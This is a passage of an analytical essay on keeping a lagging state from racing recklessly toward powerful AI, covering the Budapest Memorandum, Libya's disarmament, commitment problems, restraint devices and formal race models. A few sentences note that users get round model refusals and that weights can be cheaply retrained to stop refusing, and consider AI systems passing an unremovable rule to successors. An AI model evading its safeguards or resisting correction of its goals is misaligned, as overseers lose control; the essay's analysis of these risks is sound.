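The Budapest Memorandum does not promise to defend Ukraine, though people often describe it that way. The only help it mentions is a request for Security Council action if nuclear weapons are involved, and Russia can veto that action. In the first five points the powers "reaffirm" obligations they had largely accepted already, and the memorandum sets no penalty for breaking them.

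Part of the confusion comes from translation. The Budapest Memorandum's English title refers to "assurances", which American officials preferred because "guarantees" suggested a commitment like NATO's. The Russian and Ukrainian titles use the ordinary word for guarantees, and all three versions are equally valid. Blinken OSA Archivum's *Nuclear Disarmament and the Budapest Memorandum* quotes a Hungarian daily, which reported at the time that the three countries had provided "security guarantees".

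In early 2014 Russia seized Crimea and supported an armed uprising in eastern Ukraine. President Putin argued that a revolution in Kyiv had created a new state, with which Russia had signed no agreements. American, British and Ukrainian ministers met to consult, and the Russian foreign minister declined to join them. In February 2022 Russia launched a full-scale invasion. Britain and the United States imposed sanctions and sent a great deal of military aid, which the Budapest Memorandum did not require.

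Russia broke its promise not to attack Ukraine. Britain and the United States kept theirs, but this did Ukraine little good because neither had been likely to attack. A promise not to attack is useful only if it comes from a state with both the means and a motive to do so.

It is less clear that Ukraine made a mistake by signing. Keeping the arsenal would have meant replacing the Russian controls, paying for upkeep during an economic collapse and probably facing sanctions. The promise also lasted almost 20 years, although Russia may have had other reasons for not invading during that time.

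A state that lagged in AI would need a promise that lasted much longer, since it might never catch up. If it saw only a 3% chance each year that the leader would break the promise and attack, it would face about a 50% chance of attack within 23 years by its own estimate. Governments change over that time, and new ones take a different view of their predecessors' commitments.

### Why compliance has to bring safety

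If a leader threatens a laggard to make it race carefully, the laggard will want to know what happens after it obeys. Let p be the chance of punishment if it defies the threat, r the chance of punishment if it complies, c the cost of punishment and v the cost of doing what the leader demands. The laggard complies only if

(p − r) × c > v.

Whether the threat works depends on the difference between p and r. In the original example, the laggard loses 11 by giving up the gamble. If it would lose 50 by being punished, the chance of punishment must be more than 22 percentage points higher after defiance than after compliance. Chances of 60% and 30% would be enough. If the leader then built up its forces and the chances rose to 90% and 75%, the threat would be more frightening, but the laggard would no longer have enough reason to comply because the difference would be only 15 points.

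This may help explain why strong states are bad at getting their way by threats. Pauly cites counts in which American threats succeeded only 18%, 29% or 31% of the time, depending on the method. These counts may understate how well threats work, since a government that is easily frightened may give in before anyone threatens it openly. Even so, the country with the strongest military failed surprisingly often.

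Sechser (2010) argues in *Goliath's Curse* that a weak state may resist even a believable threat because it worries that a reputation for giving in would invite more demands. The stronger state can compensate by asking for less or adding a payment, but Sechser argues that its military strength makes it harder to judge how much compensation to offer. The weak state's worry about its reputation is a reason to pair a demand for caution with a benefit.

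Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, offer a simpler explanation. The weak state resists because it expects intolerable demands whatever it does, so it might as well keep what it has. They mention China's entry into the Korean War in 1950. The political scientist Thomas Christensen has argued that the American crossing into North Korea that October convinced Mao that war with the United States was inevitable. After that, Mao dismissed American promises of restraint.

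Cebul and colleagues tested their account in a survey of 1,028 Americans in March 2018. Respondents read about an imagined crisis in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands that Japan administers. Some read that China was militarily stronger in the region and others that the United States was. Separately, some read that China had kept to an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam, and others that it had later demanded more. Respondents then recommended a course of action and rated, on five-point scales, how likely China was to challenge American forces if the United States refused and if it conceded.

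Chinese superiority made the threat more believable by 0.40 points and the assurance less believable by 0.18. A record of restraint towards Vietnam made the assurance more believable by 0.34 points, had no clear effect on the threat, and made respondents about 13% less willing to resist the demand. Superiority also reduced resistance, because in this scenario it strengthened the threat more than it weakened the assurance.

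The effects are modest, and the respondents were ordinary citizens giving advice about some islands. Assurances might matter more to a government that fears for its survival, though the survey did not test this. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage would be an extreme case. Nobody would doubt its threats, and the laggard would have little besides the leader's past behaviour to judge its promises by.

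A state that complies may still suffer for reasons the stronger state did not intend. Pauly mentions that the complying state may face other demands backed by the same punishment, another enemy with its own plans, or new threats based on what its concession revealed. Iraq destroyed its banned weapons programmes in the 1990s but never fully disclosed them, and its leaders came to believe that compliance would never end the sanctions. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

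### Libya's disarmament and Qaddafi's fall

Libya is the best-known case of a hostile government that gave up a nuclear programme under threat. American threats became more believable after the attacks of September 2001, and Libya's ruler, Muammar Qaddafi, at first responded by expanding the programme. Around the end of that year, Libya paid A. Q. Khan's network at least $100 million for an enrichment plant.

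Libya's secret talks with American and British intelligence officers began in March 2003. The United States invaded Iraq that month, and graffiti in Tripoli read "Today, Saddam. Tomorrow, Qaddafi." Qaddafi feared that if he admitted to having a weapons programme, the United States would use this as a reason to attack.

The negotiators tried to calm this fear. They hid the talks from Israel and from American officials who might have wrecked them. In October they seized centrifuge parts from a ship bound for Libya and told the Libyans privately instead of announcing it. Qaddafi's son later said this discretion had reassured his father. When American troops captured Saddam in December, Qaddafi hesitated again, and Prime Minister Tony Blair spoke with him by telephone for half an hour. Libya announced on 19 December that it would disarm.

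The promises Qaddafi received were weaker than many later accounts suggest. The Libyans asked for a non-aggression pact early in the talks, but the Americans and British told them to disarm first. On the day of the announcement, President Bush said that Libya's "good faith will be returned" and that it could regain a secure place among nations and, over time, far better relations with the United States (Bush (2003), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). According to Pauly, the United States never put a formal security assurance in writing. Britain did in a joint letter of June 2006, in which it and Libya promised not to use force against each other's territory or political independence, but nobody promised to help Qaddafi against a revolt.

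Libya received much of what it had sought. The United States lifted most of its sanctions and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. In February 2011, Libyans rose against Qaddafi, who responded with force. The Security Council authorised military action to protect civilians, and the United States, Britain, France and others began bombing in March. The campaign continued until his government fell, and rebels killed him in October.

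Pauly believes that both Britain and the United States broke their word. The charge is stronger against Britain, which had signed the letter, although the Security Council's approval gave it a legal basis for using force. Pauly also looked at accounts of the White House meetings before the intervention. None of President Obama's senior advisers appears to have raised the 2003 agreement, so the eight-year-old promise was apparently never weighed against other aims. A few junior staff worried that countries such as Iran would conclude that they needed nuclear weapons, but the discussion moved on.

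Disarmament may not have led to Qaddafi's death. In 2002 Libya was operating only one small group of nine centrifuges, and it might not have had a bomb by 2011 anyway. Still, Pauly (2025), in *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*, observes that North Korea cites Libya as a reason to keep its weapons, while Iran made its 2015 deal despite Libya's example. A broken promise to one state evidently makes later promises to others harder to believe, without making agreement impossible.

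### Whose losses a guarantee has to cover

The British letter protected the Libyan state, which still exists, but offered nothing to Qaddafi personally, even though he had made the decision to disarm. Rulers can lose office, liberty or life in a defeat that their country survives, so a guarantee to the country may leave its ruler as desperate as before.

The political scientist Hein Goemans developed this point in *War and Punishment* (2000), before his work with Fey. Democratic leaders who lose a war usually lose office but keep their freedom. Harsh dictators can often suppress their opponents after a small defeat and stay in power. Rulers of partly repressive states may face prison, exile or death after even a small defeat. A catastrophic defeat could hardly be worse for them, so they fight on in the hope of winning. Goemans put Germany's First World War government in this group.

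Suppose the ruler in the running example expects prison or death after either a defeat or a disaster, and values both at −50. Another country could offer safe exile, which the ruler values at 0.

| What the ruler expects | Careful path | Reckless path |
|---|---|---|
| Prison or death after a defeat or a disaster | −35 | −18.5 |
| Safe exile after either | 10 | 21 |
| Safe exile after a defeat, but not after a disaster | 10 | 6 |

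If exile is available whatever happens, it is another unconditional limit on the ruler's losses, so the ruler gambles. If the ruler would lose the offer after a disaster, the ruler prefers caution even without payment, but only if at least 81% sure that exile will be safe.

Few rulers today could be sure of staying safe in exile. Charles Taylor, the president of Liberia, accepted exile in Nigeria in 2003 to end a civil war. Nigeria handed him over in 2006, and an international court later sentenced him to 50 years in prison. In June 2011 the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Muammar Qaddafi, Libya's leader, while several governments were still discussing where he might go into exile. Daniel Krcmaric argues in *The Justice Dilemma* (2020) that such prosecutions have made exile much less attractive to rulers responsible for atrocities, who now have more reason to fight to the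 end. They may also deter other rulers from committing atrocities, so making exile safer could weaken that deterrent.

Exile is a less natural offer to the head of a large state that has lost an AI race, because that ruler would probably expect to stay in office. A promise not to interfere in the country's politics would be worth more. The leading state cannot promise that the ruler's domestic rivals will forgive the defeat, but it can offer terms that the ruler can present at home as something other than surrender. Britain declined to do this for Germany in December 1916.

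## How the leader in AI could make a promise of restraint believable

Even generous terms are worth little to a state that is behind if the leader will soon be strong enough to ignore them. The leader may sincerely intend to keep its promise, then find after it has won that it can break it without consequence. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it is also why a state may build a weapon while it still can instead of relying on later payments.

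### Why a rising state cannot easily bind itself

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when war destroys things they could have divided. Part of the answer is that no court or police force can make a state keep a bargain. Fearon compares some states to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can believe the other's promise not to shoot, and the threat of later retaliation doesn't help because a dead victim can't retaliate.

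A state that is losing ground may therefore attack while it is still strong. In Fearon's account, it may do so even if it does not expect the rising state to attack, because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, when a stronger rival with ordinary ambitions asks for more. In 1914, German and Austrian leaders worried about what a more powerful Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint there, but Fearon calls such a deal "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing".

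Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) gives a formula for how large a shift in power must be before no promise can prevent a war. Suppose two states divide an income of 1 each year. A war would permanently destroy a share d of this income, and the winner would take the rest. The rising state would win a war fought this year with probability p, and one fought next year or later with the higher probability p + s.

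From next year the rising state will insist on at least (p + s)(1 − d), because it could expect that much from fighting. The declining state can count on whatever remains. If it fights now, it can expect (1 − p)(1 − d) a year, so it prefers war if

(1 − p)(1 − d) > 1 − (p + s)(1 − d),

which simplifies to

s(1 − d) > d.

For instance, if war would destroy 20% of the income, the declining state fights when the shift is larger than 25 percentage points. The rising state could hand over all of this year's income, but one year's income matters little to a government that cares about the long run.

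A decisive strategic advantage is the extreme case. The leader would be almost certain to win a war, so it would accept no less than 1 − d, and the laggard could rely on no more than d. In the running example, if taking everything by force would waste 5 of the 100, the laggard cannot count on more than 5, whatever the leader has promised, but it needs 26.8 to stay careful. Even 5 may be optimistic, because a leader that already controls the income from AI can stop paying and leave the laggard to decide whether to start a war it would lose.

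A promise not to attack may be easier to believe than a promise to pay, because the leader has its own reasons not to attack a laggard whose nuclear weapons it cannot destroy. Some analysts worry that AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a defence that stops every missile. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports Fearon's argument that countermeasures could defeat such attempts even by a superintelligent system. If he is right, China would not need to rely on American goodwill for its survival, though it could hardly threaten nuclear war over a missed payment.

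### How much trust the laggard needs

In the running example, let c be the chance, in the laggard's view, that the leader will actually pay the promised benefit L. If the leader breaks its promise, the laggard gets nothing. The careful path is then worth 10 + 0.9cL and the reckless path 21 + 0.49cL, so the laggard stays careful if

L > 26.8/c.

| Chance that the leader pays, in the laggard's view | Benefit the leader has to promise |
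|---|---|
| 100% | 26.8 |
| 75% | 35.8 |
| 50% | 53.7 |
| 30% | 89.4 |
| 27% | about 100 |

If the laggard thinks the chance c that the leader will keep its promise is below about 27%, even a promise worth as much as victory will not persuade it to take the careful path. Unlike most figures in the example, this limit does not depend on how the laggard feels about risk, because when victory and the promised benefit are both worth 100, the laggard ends up with either 100 or nothing. Its probability of getting 100 is 0.10 + 0.9c on the careful path and 0.21 + 0.49c on the reckless path. The careful path has the better odds only if c is above 11/41, or about 26.8%.

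As the laggard's trust falls, each further loss of trust adds more to what the leader must promise. A drop from 100% to 75% adds about 9 to the promise, while a drop from 50% to 30% adds about 36. A device that makes the leader only slightly more trustworthy could therefore greatly reduce what it must promise, provided the laggard already trusts it somewhat.

### Future power and changing intentions

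*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) is the most detailed study of what such devices might be. It examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, which Patell and Guest call "trampling". The aim is to keep a frightened rival from starting a preventive war. Patell and Guest mention only in a footnote that the same fear might lead foreign governments to develop AI recklessly, and they do not discuss promises to share income. Much of their analysis applies to both reckless development and income-sharing promises.

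AI worsens two problems with making a promise of restraint believable. The power-shift problem is that a penalty large enough to restrain the United States today might be trivial once powerful AI has made the country far richer and stronger. The type-shift problem is that a state's intentions can change. Elections bring in new people, and officials who have never held overwhelming power may want different things once they have it. A rival that trusts the current president could therefore still worry about the next one.

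To show that it means what it says, a leader can accept a cost. Patell and Guest use a classification by the political scientist Kai Quek:

| Type of cost | When the leader pays | How it depends on the leader's later conduct | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Paid only if the leader breaks its promise | Disgrace after breaking a public pledge |
| Sunk cost | At once | Paid whatever the leader does | Mobilising troops |
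| Installment cost | Later | Paid whatever the leader does | Maintaining a base abroad |
| Reducible cost | At once | Recovered if the leader keeps its promise | A deposit held by a third party |

The paper's appendices compare these costs in a simple game. The leader is either restrained, in which case it gains nothing by trampling its rival, or aggressive, and the rival cannot tell which. The leader chooses how large a cost to accept, and the rival then either starts a preventive war or waits. If it waits, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to use it.

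Suppose an aggressive leader would gain 60 by exploiting the rival, and each side would lose 40 in a preventive war. A restrained leader would pay a sunk cost of up to 40 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would pay up to 100, because avoiding the war saves it 40 and lets it gain the 60. An aggressive leader will therefore match any payment a restrained leader is willing to make, so the rival learns nothing from seeing the payment. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

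A penalty that applies only if the leader attacks is more useful. If it is at least 60, even an aggressive leader has no reason to attack, so the rival no longer needs to know which type of leader it faces. A deposit of 60 that the leader forfeits by attacking has the same effect. A penalty would reveal the leader's type only in the unusual case where it was at least 100 and an aggressive leader would lose at least 40 by leaving its advantage unused. An aggressive leader would then prefer an early war to making the promise.

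A penalty this large is hard to find. American voters may not mind if their government breaks a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seems to gain from it. Foreign governments might mind very much but have no way to punish a state with a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest think the loss of reputation would still be some deterrent, since the United States might prefer being admired to ruling as a tyrant, but they doubt it would be enough by itself.

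The appendices also give a numerical example of the type-shift problem. If the rival would lose 100 by being trampled and 40 by fighting a preventive war, it waits only if it sees at most a 40% chance that a restrained leader will turn aggressive. Patell and Guest present this as a way for a tied-hands promise to break down, but in their model a penalty of 60 would also deter a leader that turned aggressive later. Changing intentions matter only if the penalty is too small to begin with or the temptation outgrows it. The second is quite likely with AI, because nobody can say in advance how much the winner would gain.

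A laggard deciding whether to gamble would probably tolerate less doubt than one deciding whether to go to war. Reckless development requires a much smaller sacrifice than fighting a nuclear power, and a government can do it in secret. If gambling required the rival to sacrifice 10 instead of 40 and protected it just as well, then under the same formula it would gamble as soon as it saw more than a 10% chance that the leader's intentions would change.

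### Political and legal measures

Patell and Guest suggest several steps the United States could take soon. Regular diplomacy would let officials repeat their assurances after each change of government and find out whether other countries believed them. Presidents could appoint military and civilian leaders with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty. The Defense Department could tell more members of Congress about secret weapons programmes that rely on AI.

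Congress could also take back some control over the use of force. The Constitution gives it the power to declare war, but presidents have often started smaller operations without asking Congress. The law requires them to end unauthorised hostilities within 60 days. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that this limit did not apply to its air strikes in Libya because they did not count as hostilities. A bill from 2014 would have required the president to consult Congress about any significant armed conflict, which it defined as combat involving American troops for more than a week. An attack by AI-designed weapons might fall outside that definition, because it could be over in an afternoon and involve no troops.

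These measures mostly make a broken promise more embarrassing. They would also slow down a president who wanted to attack and give opponents within the government a chance to object. A rival that has seen American policy change after elections will probably not regard a rule as permanent if Congress can repeal it.

### Removing the option to attack

A leader could try to make it impossible for itself to trample its rivals, instead of only accepting penalties if it does. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. Such a guarantee might ensure that the country's AI systems lack dangerous abilities, such as designing weapons that would disarm a rival, or that they refuse to use those abilities even when an operator asks.

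One way to make a promise of restraint more believable is to write it into a model specification, a document in which a developer sets out how its AI should behave. The specification could require the system to respect the sovereignty of other states, which the United States has already promised to do in the UN Charter. This would be a modest signal of intent even if American officials could get around it. It would not be a guarantee, because developers have no reliable way to make a system refuse requests. Users often find ways to get answers that developers tried to block.

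The rival would also have to check that the guarantee was real. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing. The rival would need evidence that nobody had done so, and that the United States was not running another system in a secret data centre. Finding secret systems could require tracking much of the computing power in the country.

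Hardware might make it easier to check whether the leader is keeping its promise. Researchers have proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, devices attached to AI chips that would prevent certain uses, but these might take several years to develop. They also cannot solve the problem that ordinary research has military uses. An AI that refuses to design weapons could still discover a material or manufacturing method that engineers then use in weapons. A rule strict enough to prevent this would block much useful science.

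Guarantees also have to hold for the next generation of AI. The promise fails if a system that respects sovereignty helps to build one that does not. Developers could give each system a rule to respect sovereignty and require it to pass that rule on to its successor. But a badly written rule is dangerous if nobody can remove it, and safety researchers generally want people to be able to correct an AI's goals.

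### Escrow, active shields and automatic degradation

Patell and Guest call the remaining devices speculative. They think the United States would be very unlikely to accept them today, and they are not sure that it should.

In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds something valuable that the leader loses if it breaks its promise. Money is a poor choice, because the leader could wait until it had the deposit back and then attack. AI chips might be better, because the leader could use them over the internet without ever bringing them home. The United States could keep a large number in a country over which it has little control, and that country could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked.

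It would be hard to know how many chips were enough, particularly if the leader's economy later grew so much that losing them hardly mattered. A leader with overwhelming military power might also take the chips back by force. The host could destroy them as soon as it noticed an attack on the rival, so the leader would have to strike both at once. That is harder than attacking the rival alone, but perhaps not much harder for a state with a decisive strategic advantage.

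An active shield is a weapon that can fire only after somebody else has attacked. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. The rival would have to verify that the restriction worked and that the leader did not also have plenty of ordinary weapons. The shield's owner would have an incentive to fake an attack to unlock it, and an enemy would have an incentive to hide a real attack to keep it locked. Location limits are simpler, since a missile that switches itself off over a rival's territory needs only to track its own position.

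Automatic degradation would punish the leader for attacking by disabling some of its assets, for example by cutting power to its military data centres. The closest precedent is the rule in the 2015 Iran deal under which UN sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A false alarm could leave the leader defenceless, so an enemy would have reason to cause one. An emergency override would reduce this danger, but an aggressive leader could use it to escape punishment.

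All of these devices require the laggard, or someone it trusts, to inspect the leader's most secret systems. The leader would reveal how its best AI works to the rival most eager to copy it.

### Whether partial trust is enough

Patell and Guest concede that their measures would probably not fully reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and that Washington wanted to use it. But they argue that real governments are much less sure. A rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that Washington would use it to destroy anyone. The rival may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the promise only has to last until then.

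These doubts greatly reduce the benefit needed to keep the laggard careful in the version of the running example where it values being conquered at −50. If the laggard is sure the winner will be able to conquer it, and sees an even chance that the winner will do so, it needs a benefit of 103.7. If it instead sees even odds at each of the three steps, the chance of conquest is 12.5% and a benefit of 37.8 is enough. A laggard that doubts the leader can gain a decisive advantage also has less reason to think that coming second would be a disaster.

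Uncertainty can also make things worse, because a laggard may overestimate how far ahead the leader is. Patell and Guest acknowledge that some of their measures could encourage this mistake. For example, a rival might take new rules for AI-designed weapons as a sign that such weapons are nearly ready. Official boasting does not help either. President Trump came close to telling other countries that coming second is worth nothing with his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote.

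In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja (2025) defend Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a strategy in which states threaten to sabotage any rival AI project that endangers their survival. They reject relying on trust, writing that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them." Patell and Guest quote this passage and object that Hendrycks and Khoja do not consider whether a state could build trust deliberately.

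Powell's formula supports Hendrycks and Khoja in the hardest case, where the leader is sure to win and an attack would do it little harm. But a laggard doesn't need to be certain that the leader will keep its promise. If promised 50, it needs to believe it has about a 54% chance of receiving it, which is still demanding. Threats of sabotage also require some trust, since they work only if the threatened state believes that holding back will keep it safe.

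Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, have looked for a path between these positions. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay published in February 2026, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Patell and Guest concentrate instead on what the United States could do by itself. A mutual arrangement would also bind the laggard, so the leader would get something in return for its own restraint, but it would take longer to negotiate.

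In January 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published a case for restraint by Erica Lonergan and a colleague. Lonergan had earlier criticised the hype about military AI, giving as an example the claim that a rival's progress towards superintelligence could create an opening for a disarming strike (Lonergan 2025, in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*). A government that shared her scepticism would need less reassurance than one that believed the boldest predictions about AI.

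Writers also disagree about how likely a preventive war would be. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and sees a significant risk. Rendall and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine either China or the United States risking nuclear war over apparently harmless research. They still think a government might take that risk if it could see the other side's AI rapidly improving itself.

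If war is unlikely for these reasons, reckless AI development deserves more than a brief mention. A frightened government that cannot safely attack has fewer ways to avoid defeat, but it can still cut corners in its own laboratories or sabotage its rival.

### Securing a promise to share the gains

A leader that breaks a promise not to attack might gain the whole prize, but one that stops an income-sharing payment of 26.8 saves only 26.8. A deposit in escrow slightly larger than the payment could therefore keep an otherwise peaceful leader paying. A leader willing to use force could still seize the deposit and withhold the payment, so escrow works best where something else, such as a nuclear deterrent, already rules out force.

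The third party could also hold the laggard's share of the benefits and pay it out without the leader's permission. It might hold stock in AI companies, or chips located in a neutral country. It would have to judge whether the laggard had kept to the terms, because payments that continued after a failed gamble would guarantee the laggard a minimum however it behaved. It would also have to resist pressure from the leader once the leader had won, which few countries could do for long.

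Paying early avoids the need for trust altogether. The payment is a sunk cost, so it says little about the leader's intentions, but the laggard already has the benefit and does not have to guess. It does not follow that the laggard will be careful. It keeps an early payment whether it wins or loses, so the payment affects its choice only if a disaster would destroy it. If E is the value of an early benefit that disaster would destroy, the laggard stays careful when

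0.41cL + 0.30E > 11.

If the losing state has no trust that it will receive a later benefit, an early benefit worth more than 36.7 is enough to keep it from gambling. The table shows how much the leader would have to provide early if it also promised a later benefit of 30.

| Chance that the leader pays later, in the laggard's view | Early benefit needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 75% | 5.9 |
| 50% | 16.2 |
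| 25% | 26.4 |
| 0% | 36.7 |

Early benefits reduce the laggard's incentive to gamble only if the laggard would lose them in a disaster. A prosperous economy that depends on working AI services would therefore be much more effective than money in a foreign bank that would survive the disaster. The leader pays for early benefits even if the laggard goes on to win, and it has to choose benefits that don't help the laggard gamble. Medicines and cheap energy are safer in this respect than training chips.

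Giving the laggard a share in control addresses the commitment problem most directly. Fearon points out that a rising state may want to give away some of the sources of its new strength, because this can save it from attack. European powers once did something similar by letting rivals make compensating gains when one of them took new territory. In Powell's formula, if a later war would destroy 5% of a prize worth 100, a laggard with no chance of winning that war can count on 5. With a one-in-four chance, it could count on 28.75, just above the 26.8 it needs.

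A seat on a committee would not make the leader's promise believable unless the laggard could enforce its vote. The leader might instead place half of its computing power where the laggard could shut it down. If losing that computing power would deprive the leader of half the prize, a promise to share up to half would be believable, because the leader would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would save. But the laggard could also threaten a shutdown to extort more than its agreed share, so the leader would be reluctant to accept this arrangement. Finland likewise refused to give Stalin a few small islands in 1939 because it did not trust him to stop there.

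Handing over control gradually could reduce this danger. Powell discusses a model by Fearon in which two states bargain over territory that affects their military strength. They avoid war as long as each concession changes the balance only a little. If war would destroy 20% of the prize, it becomes unavoidable only if a single concession shifts the chance of winning by about 25 percentage points. Small steps would also let each side see how the other behaved before going further. But they take time, and the leader has to begin while the outcome is still uncertain, because it would have much less reason to give up any control after winning.

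## What race models and experiments say about sharing the prize

The running example leaves out the leader's reactions. A real leader might drop some of its own safety work when a rival comes close, so a promise that calms the laggard could also change what the leader does. Economists and political scientists have built models in which both sides choose how to act. In most of them, sharing the prize makes the racers more careful if a disaster would destroy the shares. The models differ on whether a race is safer when the laggard is close behind or far behind, and in one model lower stakes prevent an agreement.

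### Why the leader gets safer when losing hurts less

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) describe teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

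A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 after a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors call e the enmity between the teams, though the teams need not hate each other. It measures the stakes of losing, which is the gap in value between victory and defeat, as a fraction of the gap between victory and disaster. In the running example, e starts at 1 because the laggard values defeat and disaster equally. Giving the laggard a benefit of 26.8 if it loses, which a disaster would destroy, lowers e to about 0.73.

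Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the stronger one is ahead by Δ. If the stronger team chooses safety s, the weaker team can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which would be worth about s − Δ to it. If it accepts defeat, it gets s(1 − e). It accepts defeat if

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ,

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The stronger team wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is larger than e. With a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80% when e is 1, 60% when e is 0.5, and zero when e is 0.2.

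The laggard here never wins and never causes the disaster, so it is not gambling for resurrection. It makes the race dangerous only by threatening to overtake the leader. A benefit for the loser weakens that threat, so the leader can slow down with less risk of losing its lead.

Averaging over all possible leads gives the overall chance of disaster. For two teams with μ at least as large as e, it is

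e/μ − e²/(3μ²).

The first column of results below uses this formula with μ = 1. The other two columns use the paper's formulas for teams that know less.

| Enmity (e) | Each team knows both capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Neither team knows either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 56% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 19% | 44% | 0% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk, but the size of the reduction depends on what the teams know. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams still cut safety in the hope that their rival is weak too. Sharing the prize would therefore do more good between rivals who can see each other's progress. More competitors generally raise the risk. With five teams that know everyone's capability, the risk is 83% at an enmity of 1.

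Armstrong and colleagues assume that everyone gets 0 after a disaster, so their result applies only to benefits that a disaster would destroy. If a team instead receives an unconditional floor of f after either a defeat or a disaster, winning is worth 1 − f more than losing and also 1 − f more than a disaster. Enmity is the first difference divided by the second, so it stays at 1 however large the floor is. If both teams have such a floor, the chance of disaster stays at 67%. The earlier result for a single decision-maker therefore also holds when both sides choose.

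### Adding a windfall clause

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the Windfall Clause to this race and assumes that every firm signs it. The winner donates a share τ of the prize to causes that the winner and loser value equally. A donated unit is worth 1 − d to each of them, compared with 1 for a unit the winner keeps.

The donations are worth the same to both firms, so they do not affect the difference between winning and losing. That difference shrinks from e to e(1 − τ), while the value of winning falls to 1 − τd. The firms then behave as if their enmity were

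e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

With e = 1 and d = 0.2, pledging half of the prize lowers enmity to about 0.56. In the two-team race with μ = 1 and full information, this reduces the average chance of disaster from 67% to 45%. Pledging the whole prize removes the risk, because nobody then gains by winning.

Firms may want to sign the clause out of self-interest. In the paper's main case, with μ = 2 and e = 0.5, each firm expects about 0.58 from the race. Pledging everything guarantees it 1 − d, so it gains if d is below about 0.42. The clause is more attractive when the race is more dangerous. With μ = 1 and e = 1, a firm expects only 0.17 from racing and would accept the clause even if it cared little for the donations.

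A firm that already knows it is ahead can also gain from sharing the prize. If d is 0.2 and a close rival forces the leader to accept a 50% chance of disaster, the leader's expected payoff is 0.50. If both firms pledge about 56% of the prize, the leader can make its AI completely safe without being overtaken, and its expected payoff rises to 0.89.

Bova and colleagues take this as evidence that the promise is credible, since firms would seldom want to leave the arrangement during the race. But a firm that has already won gains by keeping everything, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that it might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

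It is a strong assumption that rival states would value the donations equally. If the United States chose the causes and China placed no value on them, the clause would not reduce China's enmity (e) from a starting value of 1. Paying the loser directly avoids this problem.

### When the laggard cuts corners itself

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between states in which a laggard can win by luck. Each state has one of three levels of technical knowledge and may move up a level over time. In each period it can wait or try to use the technology to gain a decisive advantage. A state that uses the most powerful version it can build is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster. At the third level, the technology is safe and always works.

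Each state's payoff is 0 for winning, −e for losing and −1 for a disaster, so e means the same as before. A laggard at the first level can wait until it understands the technology better, but the leader may win in the meantime. If the laggard acts at once, it has some chance of winning with inferior technology, but a higher chance of disaster than a better-informed state would have.

The laggard cuts corners when enmity is high and its inferior technology has a reasonable chance of success. Catching up then makes the race safer, because the laggard can achieve the same performance with less risk. When enmity is moderate or the inferior technology is nearly useless, the laggard waits. If it catches up, it starts to compete, which makes the race more dangerous.

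For some values of the model's other parameters, the outcome depends on the product of enmity and the chance that an attempt with the basic technology ends the race. Suppose that chance is 15% and the laggard cuts corners when the product is above 0.1. It then cuts corners when enmity is above about 0.67, so a benefit worth a third of the difference between victory and disaster would stop it. Halving the technology's chance of success would work as well as halving enmity, so a leader might prefer export controls to payments.

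Stopping the laggard from gambling leaves some danger, because the leader and a laggard that has caught up may still take smaller risks. If those risks are 1% per attempt, both states wait for the safe technology only when the product is 0.02 or less. That would require enmity to fall to about 0.13, at which point losing is worth nearly as much as winning.

Higher enmity never makes this race safer. Safer technology sometimes increases the danger, because states become willing to use versions they would otherwise avoid. In one of the paper's examples, with an enmity of 0.3, both states always use their most powerful version if its risk of disaster is below about 17% per attempt. Above 17%, the laggard holds back. Lowering the risk from just above 17% to just below it therefore raises the overall chance of disaster. Safety improvements backfire less often at high enmity, because hostile states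 are already using the dangerous versions.

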